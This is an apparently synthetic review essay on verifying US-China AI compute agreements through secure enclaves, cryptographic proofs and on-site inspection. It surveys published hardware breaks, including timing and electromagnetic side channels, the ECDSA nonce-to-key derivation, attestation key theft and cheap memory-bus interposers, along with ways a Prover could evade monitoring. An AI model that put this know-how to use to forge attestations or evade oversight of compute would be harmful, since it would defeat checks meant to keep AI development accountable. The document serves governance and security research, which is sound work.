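# Track records of secure hardware, deployed cryptography and inspection regimes against determined adversaries

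## Three ways to check a rival's claims, and what counts as failure

Verification means finding out whether another party has done what it promised. States have verified limits on missiles and nuclear material for decades, and since about 2023 researchers have studied whether limits on artificial intelligence could be verified too. The proposals rely on tamper-resistant chips, cryptographic proofs and human inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into infrastructure-based, proof-based and oversight-based verification. All three kinds of tool have been used outside AI, some for a long time, against people determined to defeat them.

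In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines how one state could check that a rival's data centre trains only the AI models it has declared, using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a fixed amount of computation, and may carry it out only under monitoring. Daley assumes that both governments value warning of the other's progress more than the chance of a secret lead. If either expects a lead to become permanent, the agreement will fail however much monitoring equipment is used.

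*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies two terms from computer science to treaties. The Prover is the party whose conduct is in question and who may want to cheat, and the Verifier checks the Prover's claims. Under a reciprocal treaty each state is both. The Verifier must establish four things: that the Prover really did the work it declared, that this work complies with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that no large data centre is undeclared. The Prover needs to defeat only one of these four checks, and will pick the easiest. Suppose the Verifier would catch a forbidden training run nine times in ten at a declared site and once in ten at an undeclared one. The Prover will then build an undeclared site, so the regime as a whole catches about one in ten.

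### A signed report from the chip

The first case is a training run that the Prover has declared, using a program both sides have agreed on. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A secret key is a long random number that its holder can use to sign messages digitally. Anyone else can check a signature with the matching public key but cannot forge one.

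An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor that should stay private and unaltered even if the machine's owner is hostile. When the agreed program loads into the enclave, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with its secret attestation key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The Verifier, on another continent, checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches the agreed program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that even when every check passes, the evidence is only as trustworthy as the enclave, the Verifier's list of approved software and the manufacturer's attestation service.

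An attestation about one program at start-up does not yet show what a whole data centre has computed. Baker and colleagues sketch chips that would sign a certificate for each finished job, stating which code and data produced the model. The chips would accept only system software that makes these certificates compulsory, so the Verifier could look for gaps. This method gives the most direct view of the computation, and the Prover need not hand over the model. Part of it works now. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined showed that several organisations can jointly inspect a program and then run it on data they keep private from one another.

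The attestation key is the weak point because someone who extracts it can sign a false report about anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that this includes the chip's location.

### A mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover convince the Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Prover first fixes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) with a commitment, a short fingerprint that hides the weights but prevents the Prover from changing them later. It then translates the computation into equations and must show that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

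Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the Verifier can gain confidence in the Prover's claim without repeating the computation. In one common method, sumcheck, the Verifier answers each of the Prover's messages with a random number, and each exchange halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes thirty exchanges. A Prover that starts with a false total must keep every later message consistent with it without being able to predict the random numbers, and will almost certainly fail.

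*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines three properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means an honest Prover can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a dishonest Prover with any feasible amount of computing power has a negligible probability of passing. Zero knowledge means the Verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement. Such proofs are attractive because none of these definitions involves a chip manufacturer.

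A proof takes between milliseconds and seconds to check but can take far longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (a small adjustment to a trained model) takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would take some 250 years on the same hardware. Proving the output of a finished model is much faster. Attestable, one of the systems Xia and colleagues survey, can prove 53 tokens (word fragments) a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip.

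Liang and colleagues avoid the computation that proving training would require by leaving the training history out of the proof. The Prover commits to the finished model before the Verifier chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations they benchmarked took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The proof establishes what the committed model does on those questions, but not how the Prover trained it or whether a second model exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a different method, in which the Prover saves snapshots of the model during training and the Verifier reruns chosen stretches, on computers that both sides trust, to check that one snapshot leads to the next. A Prover might fake snapshots, and Baker and colleagues note that catching this takes further tests.

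The word "only" is the hardest part of the original question to settle with cryptography. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that would hash all traffic on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The Verifier keeps the hashes and later picks some at random, and the Prover must produce the original data for a check inside a secure facility. If the Prover has misreported a fraction $p$ of the records, $k$ checks catch at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With one record in a thousand misreported, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching one, however much traffic there was. The aim is to stop the results of secret work from leaving. The devices would miss a disk carried out in someone's pocket, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is physically watching the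 building.

### People at the site

Inspectors could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips do not leave, none of which needs new technology. They could also interview staff and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Neither inspectors nor cameras can see what the machines are calculating, but inspectors have the advantage in looking for undeclared sites, since a signed report or a proof normally covers only the machine that produced it.

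That search is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a catalogue by the research organisation Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a state's own satellites and intelligence services ("national technical means" in treaty language) should find more. Satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

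Giving inspectors access also exposes the Prover to spying. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept when every visit was also a chance to spy, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Harack thinks software could ease the problem, because both sides can read an inspection program in full and confirm that it retains only what it needs, which they cannot do with an inspector's memory.

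### Four kinds of failure

A break is a demonstrated way to defeat a guarantee that a scheme should have given. A violation is actual conduct against the rules. People use the word "failure" loosely for both, and it covers at least four different events:

- Researchers show a break in a laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, forged attestations for current server processors with equipment costing under $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in the wild.
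- An adversary uses a break. In the early and mid-2010s, as Baker and colleagues recall, iPhone owners commonly "jailbroke" their phones, defeating the feature that restricts them to approved system software.
- The Verifier misses a violation. Before 1991 Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was inspecting its declared sites.
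- The Verifier detects a violation and nobody punishes it. In February 2003 the IAEA reported North Korea to the United Nations Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006.

Researchers may publish a way to break a safeguard, and years may pass without anyone using it to commit a violation. A state can also cheat without defeating any seal, key or camera, by building a secret plant. The North Korean case differs from both because the inspectors did their job, which is to verify compliance and refer apparent violations to states, mainly through the Security Council, for enforcement. A sceptic could fairly criticise the treaty because detection doesn't deter anyone who expects to go unpunished. That criticism is no reason to prefer chips or proofs, which also provide only evidence, unless the chip itself blocks forbidden work.

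Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a Prover that shuts inspectors out is hiding something, but perhaps only a trade secret. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation practice, or writing the treaty so that refusing inspection is itself a breach of procedure.

### A Prover that owns the machine

Every guarantee holds against only some attackers. A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, and those for commercial enclaves leave out much of what a state can do. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD, the other large maker of server processors, took the same position and planned no fix, according to The Hacker News. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software in the cloud, explicitly assumes that whoever racks and cables the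 machine will not attack it physically. Users must therefore trust the cloud company to guard the hardware, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) takes the opposite view, that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are meant to protect against.

The manufacturers' position is defensible for a bank that rents a cloud server, because the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little to gain from tampering with its own memory chips. Under a treaty, however, the Prover has the cloud company's role. It owns the machine and can take its time opening it. It controls the building, so it decides who enters, how long they wait and what is in the next room. Its authority over the staff weakens whistleblower schemes, which depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. It can also spend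 billions on a hidden site or on years of trying to break one model of chip. Harack expects present-day enclaves to be adequate for commercial models of low to medium sensitivity, but would not count on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

A Prover may distrust the Verifier too, and suspect that a chip from the Verifier's country contains hidden functions. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

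Zero-knowledge proofs assume a more hostile Prover than enclaves do. Soundness has to hold even if the Prover ignores every instruction, so owning the machine doesn't help the Prover defeat the mathematics. It may well help the Prover attack the software that implements the mathematics, or the cables and cameras that connect a proof to a real building. Inspection regimes were developed with hostile states in mind, but they depend on the Prover's consent, which a government can withdraw.

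### What the records have to answer

No treaty yet uses these tools to verify rules on AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a Prover could bypass both the chips' security features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. The evidence therefore has to come from related uses: phones and cloud processors, the encryption that already protects communications, and the inspection of weapons programmes.

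To read that evidence fairly, we need to ask the same questions about each record. Who attacked, and with what money and access? A state laboratory may be able to open a chip that hobbyists could not. Which property failed, and how much did it cost to defeat? Did anyone use the break to cheat, and for how long before the other side noticed? Who noticed also matters, because intelligence services, unlike academics, usually do not publish what they find. After discovery, could the parties withdraw trust from one stolen key (revocation) and carry on, or did they have to replace every machine? And where a regime used several methods, did the others still work after one failed?

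## The case for secure hardware, and the chips that have resisted attack

The fullest case for secure hardware is a three-part study from April 2025, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It proposes adding security systems called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, to AI chips so that the owner can prove how it uses them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that two rival states could settle their suspicions if a neutral party inspected everything and reported only whether each side had kept the rules. But it would be extremely hard to find a party that all the major powers would trust with so much access, so the plan is to have a device inspect and report instead.

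### The FlexHEG proposal

A FlexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer with a published design. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, checks the chip's work against a rule and signs the result. The secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the AI chip, and destroys the signing key if anyone breaks in.

Power meters and satellites give only indirect evidence of what a chip is computing. The strongest design in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts a guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The processor can log what goes in and out, and recompute a sample of the results to confirm that the chip ran the declared program. Because it recomputes only a sample, the processor can be small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 main computing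 units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, and the work of any one chip looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors would therefore exchange encrypted messages and combine their records into a statement about the whole run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between chips would take about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power.

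The proposal's main benefit to a suspicious government is secrecy. The Verifier might learn that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without learning the exact amount or anything about the design. The Verifier could run a confidential test on the Prover's model without revealing the test or seeing the model. States could also configure the device to block forbidden work, which Petrie and colleagues consider useful against terrorists who do not fear punishment and states too powerful to punish. However, the device can't detect a user's intentions. A model that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

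None of this works unless the enclosure is secure. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties. If drilling changes the readings, the device erases its keys. Another design derives the key from tiny physical irregularities in the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key and no battery is needed.

How drastically an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on the adversary. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the treaty must leave no trace, so Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough, provided inspectors can examine it. A state that openly leaves the treaty has no need to hide tampering, so to stop it from using the AI chip, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could reach the electronics.

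Petrie and colleagues require the enclosures to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". They are confident that some version of the proposal is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The resources needed to break into each device may matter more than whether a state can do it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that smuggling a finished model out of the protected machines might take only one compromised device, whereas breaking rules on AI development would take many. If a laboratory needed a month to open each enclosure, the delay would do little to protect a model from theft, but it could make a secret training run on ten thousand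 chips impractical.

### Phones, consoles and security modules

Phones and games consoles provide the best evidence for optimism, because their makers had to defend them against the people who bought them. In that respect they are more like the treaty case than a rented server is.

iPhones improved a great deal. Baker and colleagues, in their working paper for the research organisation RAND, quote a 2024 assessment by Aarne and others of jailbreaking, which had been common a decade earlier. By 2024 it worked only on phones whose owners had not updated the operating system for several years. Baker and colleagues inserted a qualification into the quotation: this is true of publicly known methods. Anyone who has a private method and wants to go on using it has every reason to keep quiet.

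Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, lasted longer. Pure Xbox (2026), an Xbox news site, reports that more than 12 years passed before anyone properly hacked it. In early 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which briefly disturbs the processor's supply voltage at two precise moments as the console starts. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the first disturbance made the processor skip the step that sets up memory protection, and the second diverted it to data that Gaasedelen controlled. Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to observe what the processor was doing.

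TechSpot, a technology news site, calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The attack targets the boot ROM, the first program the chip runs. Microsoft cannot patch that program because it is permanently fixed in the silicon at the factory. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the damage is limited because the method works only on the original console and is too complex for widespread use.

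Twelve years is an impressive result for a product that anyone could buy and take apart, but it's less reassuring as a precedent for a treaty. The console's owners wanted free games or to enjoy solving a puzzle, and nobody has reported a state laboratory spending years on it. The weakness was there from the start, and the twelve years don't show how long a well-funded team would have needed.

Dedicated security modules have the best formal credentials. FIPS 140 is a United States government standard for cryptographic hardware, and its highest rating, level 4, requires an enclosure that responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with that rating on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about their defences. Petrie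 and Aarne think this is because attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware than in cryptography, so designers commonly rely on secrecy. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a strong device from one that few people have studied.

### Why these devices lasted

The part of a device that guards its secrets is usually small and does little else. Secure elements, the chips inside bank cards and passports, are the purest example. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes their designers' rule as "simpler-is-safer": the chip stores keys, signs and checks signatures, and its makers avoid adding other functions. A small design gives attackers fewer openings and is easier to audit.

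Apple and Microsoft also chose the hardware for their products, wrote the system software and decided which updates to issue, so each could fix a vulnerability without negotiating with many suppliers. Both had time to learn from attacks on earlier products. Hackers had defeated the Xbox 360, the previous console, by tampering with its reset signal. That method did not work on the Xbox One, so Gaasedelen attacked the supply voltage instead.

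A treaty could specify small parts and pay for years of revision, though relying on a single vendor would be harder. Console owners had no reason to suspect Microsoft of building in a backdoor for a rival player. But China would suspect an American company of doing so for the United States if that company controlled the design and updates of China's AI chips. If the two governments shared control instead, every repair would need the consent of both.

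### Certified chips that gave up their keys

A trusted platform module, or TPM, stores a computer's keys and signs messages with them, either in a separate chip or in protected software on the main processor. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) measured how long TPMs took to sign. The time depended slightly on a secret number, which made it a side channel, meaning a leak of information through something other than the intended output, such as timing or power use.

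The mathematics shows why a small leak can be fatal. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer has a permanent secret key $d$ and picks a new random number $k$ for every signature. If $h$ is the fingerprint of the message and $r$ is a number calculated from $k$, the signature consists of $r$ and

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns $k$ can rearrange this to get the permanent key:

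$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N.$$

Everything on the right except $k$ is public, so the chip must hide each temporary number as carefully as the key itself. An attacker who learns only a few bits of $k$ from each of many signatures can still calculate $d$.

Moghimi and colleagues recovered the key from Intel's software TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 observations. Recovering the key from a separate, security-certified chip made by STMicroelectronics took fewer than 40,000 observations. They also obtained a server's private key over a network by timing 45,000 connections to the server, which used a TPM to prove its identity. Each attack worked because the TPM did not run in constant time, meaning that its computations took longer for some secret values than for others.

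Five years later Roche, who works at the French security laboratory NinjaLab, found a timing leak in more highly rated chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. The time Infineon's signing software took to calculate $k^{-1}$ varied. The software first multiplied $k$ by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too short. A probe held close to the chip could pick up the timing from its electromagnetic emissions.

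Roche extracted a signing key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. An attacker would need the device for a few minutes, and then about a day of calculation, which Roche thought more engineering could cut to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Developing the attack was harder and took two years, with long interruptions. The YubiKey does not output its keys, so Roche practised on a cheap programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, onto which he could load keys he already knew. A state that operates thousands of identical AI chips would have plenty of chips to practise on.

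The flaw had probably existed for more than 14 years. Roche showed the complete attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, including TPMs. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied how far the weakness extended, but it wrote a fix that lengthens the disguising number. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group later worked on reproducing the attack.

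Roche still advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, which protect well against the much more common danger of fake login pages. An ordinary user is unlikely to face a thief with a probe and an oscilloscope. But a Prover that has the chips in its own building can easily get the few minutes of physical access the attack takes. Having to repeat the measurements and the calculation for every key would slow the Prover down.

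### What a certificate covers

The Infineon chips had passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024 under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. An accredited laboratory examines the product, and a public body such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issues the certificate. The assessment includes a search for vulnerabilities, graded from 1 to 5. The TPMs passed at grade 4 and Infineon's other chips at grade 5. Evaluators can read the source code, but Roche had to reconstruct the program from the chip's emissions because he had no such access.

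This failure is harder to excuse than a server processor's failure under physical attack, because Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models. Designers expect secure elements to protect their keys even when an attacker has the chip, and the laboratories tested them on that basis.

The eighty evaluations probably included far fewer than eighty independent searches for flaws, because many covered successive versions of the same product. Roche lists one pair of related chips that received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. An evaluator who receives a slightly revised design may well concentrate on the revisions, so an old mistake can go unnoticed repeatedly.

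A certificate records that a particular version of a product, running particular software, withstood the attacks that one laboratory tried. It can't show that no other attack exists. It also doesn't automatically cover every product that contains the same chip. Large card manufacturers often replace Infineon's cryptographic software with their own, which may remove one flaw or introduce another.

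Testing for a particular attack doesn't guarantee finding it, either. The STMicroelectronics TPM was certified to Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 level 2. According to a research summary in inks' *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019), certification testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for".

Certification still has some value because it forces a manufacturer to open its design to outside experts, and a Verifier would be foolish to prefer a chip that nobody had examined. But it can also slow repairs, because corrected software needs a new evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that after Roche's discovery the BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software, while it continued to analyze other products. A treaty that relied on certificates would need a rule for the months in which both sides know that a certified chip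 is defective.

### Obstacles for AI chips

AI chips start from a worse position than secure elements. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and they list six obstacles to trusting those features.

Hardware security in general has a mixed record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security of products from leading companies, including Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. Advocates recommend dedicated security modules, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken the guarantees of every one it had obtained.

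The second obstacle is the way companies design high-performance chips. They rarely invite the best outside laboratories to attack a product, and leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security. Nvidia uses a broader-purpose controller instead. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about this controller, because it has access to the whole chip and Nvidia appears to have checked its security code by mathematical proof. But an attacker who takes over such a controller gains the same access.

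Speed is the third problem. Protective measures can slow a chip down, and fixing a vulnerability can delay the chip's release in a market where customers pay for performance. Another expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to give up speed for security.

The treaty setting adds two more obstacles, untrusted suppliers and a Prover that controls the building. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing designs and scanning finished chips to guard against untrusted suppliers, and installing tamper-evident cameras to watch the building. Using cameras would make the hardware's security depend partly on inspection.

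The last obstacle is that manufacturers cannot fix flaws in a chip's circuits or boot ROM after it leaves the factory, although they can correct some of the software stored on it. The Xbox One shows how long such a flaw can go unnoticed. A flaw like this in an AI chip could force states to choose between replacing millions of expensive processors and continuing to use ones they know are defective.

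All six are worse when one chip both does the work and verifies it, because any security improvement then means delaying or redesigning the whole product. Baker and colleagues expect the flaws to be irreparable unless states make a major effort, though they allow that existing features might be secure enough.

### Purpose-built devices

Advocates reply that the two jobs can be separated. A guarantee processor does not have to be as fast as the best AI chip, so its designers can keep it simple and publish everything. Petrie and Aarne see the network card, which carries data between servers, as the most promising place for it. Data centres can already swap one maker's card for another's, so a serious flaw in a card would not mean replacing the AI chip beside it.

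Aarne and Petrie agree with RAND's criticism of commercial products. Manufacturers hurry to stay ahead of competitors, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge security. Aarne and Petrie expect a patient, open process with expert review to do significantly better, and point to open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as a starting point.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals who cannot agree on a supplier use two. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. Each could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. A hidden weakness in one bloc's part would then not be enough to cheat. They think this duplication might raise the cost of security from perhaps 5% of the system's cost to 10%.

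Inspectors would also take finished devices off the production line at random and dismantle them. The odds follow the same arithmetic as spot checks on network records. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, their chance of picking at least one altered device is under 10% when the attacker has altered 100 devices, 63% when the attacker has altered 1,000, and over 99% when the attacker has altered 5,000. Sampling is therefore much better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing the theft of a single model. Inspectors must also recognise the alteration when they pick an altered device.

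Separate devices deal well with the conflict between speed and security, and fairly well with distrust of suppliers and flaws that nobody can repair. But they lose some of the direct access to the chip's activity that made on-chip verification attractive. Baker and colleagues warn that a device outside the AI chip has to infer some of what happens inside it, which leaves room for error and evasion. The strongest designs would also require changes to the hardware around the chip.

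The enclosure remains the hardest part. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that physical protection is a much less established science than cryptography, and that its correctness is harder to confirm by mathematical proof. The enclosure must also suit a machine that runs hot and breaks often. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so its walls must let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, hardware faults caused most of the 466 interruptions in 54 days. Technicians cannot easily replace a part in a box that destroys its contents when they open it. Spare chips inside each enclosure could help in some layouts, at extra expense.

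Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that building the system into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, including the time for older chips to become obsolete. Adding it to existing designs might take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. Until then, they suggest relying on the enclaves in today's processors, though they think these are probably insecure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

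## How processor enclaves have been broken

A treaty could use the enclaves in today's server processors sooner than any other secure hardware, and researchers have attacked them for most of a decade. Intel released the first widely used version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. It protects a selected part of one program. Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a control program called the hypervisor, and both systems are meant to keep a virtual machine private even from whoever controls the hypervisor. Nvidia offers a similar mode, called Confidential Computing, on its AI chips.

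An enclave must prevent outsiders from reading its memory, altering it or replacing it with an old copy, and its attestation must describe the program actually running on the machine in question. Between 2018 and late 2026, researchers broke each of these guarantees on at least one manufacturer's processors.

### Leaks through speculative execution

Main memory is slow, so instead of waiting for it, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. It discards the results if the guess was wrong or the program wasn't allowed to access the data. Engineers call this speculative execution. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and another program can work out what is there by timing its own operations. Encrypting main memory doesn't prevent this, because data inside the processor stays in plain text (Intel, 2026).

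In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read an SGX enclave's secrets out of the cache, including the machine's attestation key. Intel issued fixes, but in 2020 a second attack, SGAxe, extracted attestation keys from machines that had the fixes and that Intel's attestation service still accepted as trustworthy.

Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, rank cryptographic keys as the most sensitive thing an enclave holds. In extreme cases, an attacker who obtains SGX's internal keys can undo all its guarantees. They add that automated tools for exploiting speculative execution are already circulating.

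Leaks of this kind have continued since SGX's early years. In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack that recovers data from virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to a shortcut in AMD's cache. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an address to predict where the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so a speculative read can pick up data that belongs to someone else.

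AMD's existing defences against a related group of attacks from 2025 left gaps. In one, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the processor leaves part of a virtual machine's saved state in the cache when the hypervisor deliberately makes the machine fail to start. Researchers used this gap to recover a disk-encryption key. They had altered the victim to pause while the key was accessible, which made the demonstration somewhat easier than a real theft, but they name an existing technique that would have the same effect.

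### What one attestation key is worth

Most leaks expose the contents of one enclave, but a leaked attestation key is worse because a thief can use it to forge reports. The Verifier can confirm that a report was signed with a certified key, but not that a chip signed it. A thief can therefore put the hash of the agreed program into a report, sign it on an ordinary computer and run a different program. The WireTap team, which demonstrated an attack on SGX in 2025, told The Hacker News that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

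A privacy feature made this worse in early versions of SGX. Each machine signed its reports as an anonymous member of a large group, so that nobody could trace a report to a particular computer. Customers therefore could not tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key, and a single theft cast doubt on reports from machines in the same group that nobody had attacked.

### Larger memory without freshness

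The first SGX processors protected their memory well. Kisand and Randmets describe how the processor detected any change to an enclave's memory, even if someone put back an old value, and then halted until the owner restarted it. An observer also couldn't tell whether two encrypted values stood for the same data.

A processor can do this by giving every block of memory a version number that goes up with each write, and mixing that number into the encryption so the same data looks different every time. The version numbers need protection too, since an attacker could restore an old block together with its old number. SGX therefore used a Merkle tree, in which each entry contains a check on several entries below it. The top of the tree stays inside the processor, where the attacker can't reach it, so an old block no longer matches the top.

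The tree guarantees that data the enclave reads back is the latest version, a property called freshness. But the processor may have to check a chain of entries whenever it reads memory, and the tree grows with the memory it covers. If each entry covers eight below it and each block holds 64 bytes, a tree for 256 MB has eight levels, and a tree for a terabyte has twelve levels and about 4,000 times as many entries. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a more scalable enclave, puts the practical limit of the original design at 256 MB, beyond which the hardware overheads outweighed the benefits.

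Cloud customers needed far more protected memory. In its third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors, Intel replaced the tree with a standard encryption method called AES-XTS, which let a two-processor server protect up to a terabyte. The change removed protection against replayed data, which TDX and SEV-SNP also lack. In *docs*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Dr. Greg (2020) was already discussing draft documentation that warned of this loss. The draft added that an attacker would need an interposer, a device inserted into the wiring between processor and memory.

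Intel offers an optional integrity check. The processor stores a 28-bit code beside each block and calculates it from the encrypted data, the address and secret keys. The code reveals altered data, or data copied from a different address. But Intel's list of inputs doesn't include a version number, so an old block still matches its old code.

The manufacturers partly made up for the weaker encryption with access rules. If the hypervisor on an Intel server tries to read an enclave's memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. AMD at first blocked only writes by the hypervisor, as Wilke points out in a 2025 doctoral thesis, and later added an option to block reads too. The processor enforces these rules, so they apply only to requests that pass through it. The memory modules are outside the processor, connected to it by a set of wires called the memory bus.

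### How equal data gives an observer a dictionary

Without version numbers, encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). For example, an enclave that checks training jobs might always write its verdict to one address. The table uses invented values to show what someone recording the memory bus would see.

| Job | Verdict | Ciphertext without version numbers | Ciphertext with version numbers |
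|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | 7F3A | 7F3A |
| 2 | allowed | 7F3A | C014 |
| 3 | forbidden | 91BE | 5D72 |
| 4 | allowed | 7F3A | E8A9 |

In the third column, job 3 stands out. An observer who submitted job 1 and knew it was harmless can infer that 7F3A means "allowed", and can then read every later verdict without the encryption key. In the last column, the observer has no matching values to use.

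The dictionary works for only one address. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) explains that SEV-SNP mixes the address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. This gives little protection when a program keeps using the same address.

Cryptographic software is a good target for this method. As in the attacks on TPMs, the attacker wants the temporary number $k$ used in an ECDSA signature, because it reveals the permanent key. The software that Chuang and colleagues attacked processes $k$ in groups of a few bits and copies one table entry for each group. A four-bit group, for example, needs a table of only sixteen entries. An observer who knows what those entries look like when encrypted can read $k$ group by group. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation. Constant-time software,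 which would have protected the TPMs, does not prevent this, because the encrypted data still differs from entry to entry.

### Circuit boards on the memory bus

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap interposers in four different attacks on current enclaves. In each case, the attacker also controlled the server's system software.

| Attack | Published | Cost of parts | Memory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
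| Battering RAM | September 2025 | about $50 | DDR4 | Corrupted and replayed protected memory on SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | October 2025 | under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and forged SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Forged the contents of a genuine TDX report |

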